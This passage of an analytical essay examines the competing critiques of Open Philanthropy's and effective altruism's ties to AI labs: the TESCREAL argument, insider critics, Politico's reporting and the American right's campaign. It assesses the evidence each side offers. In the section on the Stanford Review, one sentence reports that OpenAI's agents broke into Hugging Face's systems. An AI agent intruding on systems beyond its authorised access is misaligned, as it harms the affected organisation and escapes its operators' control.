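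The family tree Gebru and Torres draw is also weakest for effective altruism, the movement that matters most here. Effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty, and Open Philanthropy grew out of a charity evaluator. Bostrom's ideas reached the movement later. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris strongly supports Gebru and Torres and calls the TESCREAL bundle a far-right cult, but still finds the link between eugenics and technological improvement the least developed part of their paper and "maybe strained".

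Overlapping membership is better evidence, at least for people who belong to more than one group. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit several of the seven labels, but Globaia's lists of leading figures include Moskovitz only under effective altruism. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people talk about AGI, likewise warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk making their target look more uniform than it is.

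James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, objected to the TESCREAL label in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argued that critics had lumped separate philosophies into one reactionary bundle and imagined a Silicon Valley cabal promoting it. They want a left-wing futurism, which they think the label makes harder because it implies that hopes for technology are suspect in themselves. They repeated the objection in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*.

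Gebru and Torres write that "TESCREAList ideologies drive the AGI race", but they add that not everyone pursuing AGI holds these views. People can share an outlook without conspiring, so it is unfair to call the paper a conspiracy theory. The charge better fits some of their readers, such as Morris, who writes that "what amounts to a conspiracy of tech elites" has hijacked effective altruism. That claim goes well beyond what the funding history can support.

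### Stopping AI and speeding it up

A harder problem for the bundle is that Gebru and Torres include people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause on AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks delaying AI leads to deaths it could have prevented.

Torres argues that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, disagree about how to reach much the same future. Torres writes that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical", a line that DAIR quotes. Both expect superhuman machines and a civilisation spread across space. Effective altruists think we will get there only if we first learn to control AGI, while accelerationists think caution is the main obstacle.

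Brennan concedes much of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should settle the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to share one creed because both accept voting, free speech and equal laws. The label helps an outsider see what both sides of a debate take for granted.

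Knowing that someone belongs to the TESCREAL bundle does not tell you whether they will support AI regulation, just as a belief in liberal democracy does not tell you how someone will vote on a tax bill. In Washington, Andreessen's firm lobbied against strict safety rules while some of Open Philanthropy's grantees lobbied for them. Because the bundle puts both sides in one network, it explains little about who gets which laws passed. It does describe well what the two sides share if the complaint is that neither side's picture of the future came from the public.

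Torres's own politics are a further complication because Torres, according to Brennan, favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on whether to halt research now. Torres and Yudkowsky want a pause for different reasons, though, and Yudkowsky might one day want it lifted.

### Whether ideology explains the labs and the grants

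Shared ideology explains the labs' origins better than the present race. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI in 2010, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so quick profit is an unlikely motive for either. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, puts the claim in this historical form, describing the race as having emerged out of the movement. Once Microsoft and Google were spending billions, ordinary competition could keep the race going even if every executive abandoned transhumanism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres called the ideologies "a central reason" for the pursuit of AGI, which allows for other reasons.

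Shared ideology explains Open Philanthropy's grants as a whole less well. Gebru and Torres quote the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that someone evaluating an action can often begin by ignoring its effects over "the first 100 (or even 1,000) years". A funder that applied this rule would not pay for malaria vaccines. Brennan points out that Open Philanthropy divides its money between causes that help people now and causes that help people later.

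A donor also doesn't need longtermism to fund work on AI risk. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone within 30 years, the expected toll is 80 million deaths among the roughly 8 billion people now alive, before counting anyone unborn. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement with Torres is factual, about how likely the catastrophe is and how soon it would come.

Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that the 1% estimate comes from a community drawn to apocalyptic ideas. But they would then need to show that the estimate is wrong, and they can't do that by citing the history of eugenics.

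### Systems with defined tasks

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". Their reason is an engineering one and does not depend on the seven ideologies sharing a history. In their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific application but cannot properly test an "undefined" system such as AGI for safety.

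The builders of a program that translates medical leaflets from English into Amharic can collect a few thousand leaflets, have fluent doctors check the translations and publish an error rate. A general chatbot may give legal advice, write code and comfort a suicidal teenager, and no test set covers everything its users will try. Gebru and Torres cite Galactica, a Meta model advertised for summarising papers, solving maths problems and other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

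Gebru had already described an alternative in her Wired piece. She praised Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to revive te reo Māori under a data licence that ensures Māori people benefit first.

Gebru and Torres's argument proves a little less than they want. A company can test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, without listing every possible use. Such tests give partial assurance, and whether that is enough depends on how bad the untested failures could be. Brennan, who says the essay is mostly about Torres, doesn't address this argument.

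This is also a more direct criticism of Open Philanthropy than the eugenics history is. Open Philanthropy backed a lab trying to build general AI because it hoped to make the result safer. If nobody can show that such a system is safe, the grant helped to build something that should not exist, however sincere Open Philanthropy was. Gebru and Torres add that talk of safety helps the labs, because a company racing towards AGI can present itself as protecting humanity from it.

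### Evidence from funding and recruitment

The same issue of First Monday included *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jazwinska and colleagues. Field-building means creating a research community, for instance by paying for courses, forums and first jobs. An epistemic culture is a group's habits for deciding what counts as knowledge.

Donor-funded courses, forums and grants are a better place than nineteenth-century eugenics to look for a link between funder and labs. A student who has never heard of the Extropians could take a course that a donor paid for, discuss it on a forum the donor supports, win a grant from the same donor and then join a lab. Her beliefs could come to match the donor's without any inherited ideology, and researchers could check each step through interviews and grant records. They would still have to separate what she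 learned along the way from what led her to take the course.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of automated systems, also begins with funding. Its 2025 position paper, *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It lists this alongside OpenAI's own grants and a British government project. The group argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable puts alignment above democratic governance.

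The $336 million is a large sum for one research field, but it is about 8% of the $4 billion that Open Philanthropy had directed by late 2025. It shows that the funder took alignment seriously, but to show that alignment displaced other work, AlgorithmWatch would need to compare that sum with spending on the problems it thinks are neglected. The British project complicates an explanation based on ideology, since a government may fund such research simply because it expects powerful AI soon. The project could also mean that the funder's view of the problem has spread to governments, which is AlgorithmWatch's concern.

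Critics who write about ideology and journalists who trace funding also draw on each other's work. Gebru and Torres used investigative reporting to trace financial ties, and DAIR links to a Politico story about a cryptocurrency tycoon's gift to the Future of Life Institute, which it labels a "$665 million TESCREAL donation". That donor was not Open Philanthropy, and only the label connects the gift to it. When critics and journalists rely on the same reporting about a payment, their agreement does not independently confirm what the payment achieved.

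## How insider critics and the American right read the same ties

Gebru and Torres think Open Philanthropy misjudged AI from the start. Insider critics share the funder's fear of a catastrophe but think it handled the labs badly, and they have objected to its ties since 2017. American conservatives later looked at the same ties and concluded that the network is holding the industry back.

### Whether the funder sped up the race

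The blogger Ben Hoffman raised the earliest objection in the same year as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that if people can do anything now about the risks of superintelligent AI, OpenAI makes those risks worse. People who feared such an AI had asked researchers to work out how to give it the right goals before making AI much more powerful, but a new lab makes AI more powerful sooner. If the safety work needs 15 years and dangerous AI is 20 years away, a lab that brings the danger forward by six years would cause the work to finish one year too late instead of five years early.

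Holden Karnofsky, who took the OpenAI board seat that came with the grant, later acknowledged this objection in an interview, saying some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world because it advanced AI and added to the hype, leaving less time to prepare. He defended the grant by saying the seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. That defence depends on what he achieved on the board, which outsiders can't easily judge. Hoffman's objection is also hard to test, because Google was already working on advanced AI and nobody knows how fast it would have moved without a new rival.

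Insider critics made a related argument about investing in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who, like Moskovitz, invested in the company, has described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said Moskovitz's was similar. One critic answered that an investment looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to speak out against the company later. The same critic thought Anthropic could probably have raised the money from ordinary investors. If so, the two men's investments did little to speed the company up and mainly reduced their independence. Moskovitz did speak out later; on the day Anthropic listed, he called on it to slow down.

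### Pause campaigns and influence from within

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has argued that many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence with the labs. A shortage of money for such campaigns fits her explanation, but it could also mean that funders expect the campaigns to fail.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy work and once sat on Anthropic's board, has explained that he values quiet work because he thinks most concrete progress has come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. His examples included government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and the labs' own safety policies. He also encouraged people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to argue this "loudly and repeatedly", and he called a lack of political will the greatest barrier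 to reducing the risk.

Muehlhauser wrote that his own view since 2010 is that if anyone builds superintelligence in anything like current conditions, probably everyone dies or is severely disempowered. He is less certain once he takes other people's views into account. He is therefore unlikely to have favoured quiet work because he thought the risk was small. But this doesn't fully answer Elmore, because work on the labs' safety policies needs the labs' cooperation, and a funder that values such work has a reason not to antagonise them.

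In late 2024 Muehlhauser also publicly corrected what he saw as misconceptions about the funder's AI grants. He said its staff and grantees often criticised frontier labs, and he later posted examples a colleague had collected. Readers found mistakes in the list, and he removed two journalists whose publication the funder had never supported. He also confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said that Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors, and that good proposals were scarcer than money.

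One critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied, by the critic's estimate, about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its preferences mattered a great deal. Muehlhauser rejected that figure, at least for his own team. The critic also thought that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could hurt an applicant's chances of a grant. Muehlhauser's list of examples doesn't settle the dispute, because grantees may feel free to criticise OpenAI but still hesitate to criticise the person who pays their salaries.

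Staff have also continued to move from the funder to the labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith announced that he was leaving after almost seven years to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He had led the team that investigated how soon advanced AI would come and how dangerous it would be. Carlsmith acknowledged that lab employees who own shares lose money when they put safety first, and could lose a lot if the company dropped out of the race. Karnofsky has disclosed that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic and shares in OpenAI, but declined to say how much. He reasonably objected to people inferring his opinions from his marriage, though the amount would help readers judge how strong the conflict of interest is.

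*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published the day Anthropic went public, argues that effective altruists can't be relied on to restrain AI companies, because they have too many ties to the industry and too much sympathy for letting AI take charge. Connor Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. Williams is a software engineer who leads a PauseAI group in Reno and is "definitely not an Effective Altruist", and is therefore an insider among people worried about AI but not within effective altruism.

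AI Frontiers, which published the essay, has closer ties to Open Philanthropy than the essay's author does. According to the magazine's profile of its editor-in-chief, *Dan Hendrycks*, he also directs the Center for AI Safety, which funds the magazine. Open Philanthropy has given that centre more than $5 million. So an organisation that took Open Philanthropy's money paid to publish an attack on the movement Open Philanthropy grew out of, which doesn't fit well with the view that the whole network acts as one body. Hendrycks is also not a neutral publisher, since he has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

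Williams's charge about what effective altruists believe is harder to support. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) claims that support for "handover", meaning giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control over humanity's future, is mainstream in effective altruism. Amodei had rejected the idea the week before. Williams cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. That figure is one writer's estimate rather than a survey result, and even if it were accurate, it would not show that Coefficient Giving makes grants to bring handover about.

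The worry about money is better supported. Coefficient Giving's website asks for donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and Transformer describes this as a tempting opportunity for newly rich effective altruists. If many of those donors work at Anthropic, Coefficient Giving will be deciding how hard its grantees should press its donors' employer.

### Cruz and the Washington Examiner

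Conservatives built on Politico's reporting. Ted Cruz's letter to RAND, which is on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) but was not written on behalf of the whole committee, cites Bordelon's articles repeatedly. Cruz accepted Politico's account of RAND's role in the Biden order, but his complaint was that the order would let officials control what Americans see and say and would "protect powerful and established AI companies". He gave RAND two weeks to hand over documents about its role, its staff and its federal grants.

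Cruz also compared the order with testimony that a RAND official had given Congress in September 2023 and found all six of the official's recommendations in the order. This supports the claim that RAND influenced it. The claim about censorship is much weaker, because it relies largely on RAND's separate work on misinformation, including contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, and because requiring companies to report their safety tests doesn't restrict what their models may say.

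He also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms like Anthropic and OpenAI. This is wrong, because Open Philanthropy's money came from a Facebook fortune, and it funded OpenAI. Cruz listed another tie, Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND who left OpenAI's board in November 2023. But she left after she and other directors had tried to remove Sam Altman, so her time on the board is poor evidence that RAND served OpenAI.

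The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, focused on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Its 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. One fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the best chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work.

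In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported, using documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that Jason Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, had hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, a Georgetown centre, almost entirely. Buchanan helped design the export controls, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them.

Anthropic stands to gain if its Chinese competitors can't buy the best chips, and its letter shows that it liked the policy. But the letter came after Buchanan's work, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had asked for the policy. The documents also show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so taxpayers ultimately paid it. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner conceded that his ties to CSET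 did not mean its donors had dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Cruz had been less careful in 2024, when he told federal agencies that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside".

### The Trump administration's attacks

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025). By September 2026 others in the administration had joined the attacks. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

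Altman and Amodei had just warned loudly about AI, and Trump had quickly rejected an international slowdown. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe the campaign against effective altruism as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. They cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll shows that the worry extends far beyond one movement, though it doesn't show that the attacks backfired.

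Outside government, Shyam Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Politico had already been writing about the movement's influence for three years. Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, so he has an interest in the outcome.

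### One chain of association

The fullest version of the right's case is an investigation in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to slow the automated development of AI. Wang connects the letter to Coefficient Giving in four steps:

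1. The letter had organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode.
2. Page Hedley is one of Guidelight's leaders.
3. Hedley is also a senior adviser to the Forecasting Research Institute.
4. Coefficient Giving supplies most of that institute's money.

The first two steps are about who helped with the letter, and the last two are about Hedley's other job. Even if all the steps are correct, they prove only that someone who helped with the letter also advises a group that Coefficient Giving funds. They don't show that Coefficient Giving's money reached Guidelight, or that anyone at Coefficient Giving knew about the letter. Connections like this are easy to find around a large donor. If a donor supports 300 organisations with 20 staff and advisers each, 6,000 people are as closely connected to it as Hedley is.

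Wang's other chains have similar gaps. One runs through Longview Philanthropy, to which Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave $17.9 million. Hedley held a director's post there, but only from 2024 to 2025, after FTX had collapsed in 2022. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, gave to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political committee that gets most of its money from a group that Anthropic mainly funds. These donations show shared politics, but not that Anthropic paid Adler. The evidence on Encode is more direct, because Encode publicly lists its donors. But one of the two that Wang names, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is separate from Coefficient Giving.

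A premeditated effort would also need a plan made before 21 July. Wang notes that Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI bills two days later, and that Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign contributors and first among Obernolte's. They probably already had drafts, given how quickly they acted, and Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an earlier one. But lawmakers often have drafts ready before an event makes them urgent.

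Wang also says the network exploited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Campaigners could use that exchange without having arranged it.

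### Who pays for AI journalism

The right has also asked who pays for news about AI. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Tarbell places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian and pays their salaries. The Examiner argued that these reporters amplify their donors' fears about AI. Tarbell has since pledged to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, including grants to newsrooms (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).

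The arrangement resembles Horizon's and raises a similar problem, because donors can shape a debate by choosing whom to pay, even if they never see an article. Tarbell publishes Transformer, which Open Philanthropy primarily funded. Transformer says its funders neither choose nor review its stories, and it promises to disclose the relationship when it covers those funders. Readers of a host newspaper would need the same disclosure.

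The Stanford Review's investigation is a small piece of evidence that funding journalism doesn't always protect the funder's allies. Wang's information about the Jobs and Democracy PAC's money comes from an election database on Transformer's website, so reporting that Open Philanthropy helped pay for supplied part of the case against the network.

### Four readings compared

| Reading | What the wrong is | Who is harmed | Evidence offered | Remedy |
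|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico's sources | A donor with ties to labs pays for policy advice that stresses extinction and favours licensing | People facing bias and privacy loss now; smaller AI companies | Grant records, staff placements, interviews, a leaked email and recording | Disclose who pays; keep fellows off issues where their funders have an interest |
| Gebru and Torres | A shared ideology drives the race to AGI and presents it as safety work | People whom present systems harm; anyone exposed to systems that nobody can properly test | Intellectual history, overlapping membership, funding of labs | Stop trying to build AGI; build systems for defined tasks |
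| Insider critics | The funder helped to build up the labs and then avoided confronting them | Everyone, if AI causes a catastrophe | The OpenAI grant, the Anthropic investment, staff moves, a shortage of money for pause campaigns | Fund public campaigns for a pause; become independent of the labs |
| The American right | A movement uses fear to gain control over AI and slow it down | AI users, the US military, companies outside the favoured few | Politico's reporting, government documents, campaign donations, chains of affiliation | Reject a slowdown; investigate the movement's role in government |

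The four accounts differ on whether the network helps or hurts the AI labs. Gebru and Torres, like many of Politico's sources, think it exaggerates the danger of extinction, which makes the labs look powerful and diverts attention from the harm they already do. The right also thinks the network exaggerates the danger, but believes this hurts the industry. Insider critics think the danger is real and that Open Philanthropy was too soft on the companies creating it.

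Some of these complaints are compatible. An expensive licence could slow every frontier lab and still protect the leaders from newcomers, which is why Cruz could accuse the Biden order of discouraging innovation and protecting incumbents in the same sentence. It is harder to explain the funder's whole record as either a service to the labs or a campaign against them. It had little reason to fund groups that lobbied for permits and emergency pauses if it served the labs, and its main donors had little reason to invest in a lab if it was trying to stop them. The insiders' account explains this best, because a funder that hoped to restrain the labs while keeping their goodwill would do both.

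Critics on the left and right also both object to Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its listing will send billions of dollars to the movement. *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), published in the New York Post three days earlier, attacked Amodei's proposal to give evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, employee-like access to the labs. Barrabi objected that METR has its roots in effective altruism.

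Critics could use that tie to make opposite accusations. Insider critics could say METR was too close to Anthropic if it cleared a dangerous model, while Sankar could say an unelected movement was keeping technology from the public if METR delayed a safe one. METR's history would be the same in both cases, so people could tell which accusation was right only by looking at its decisions.
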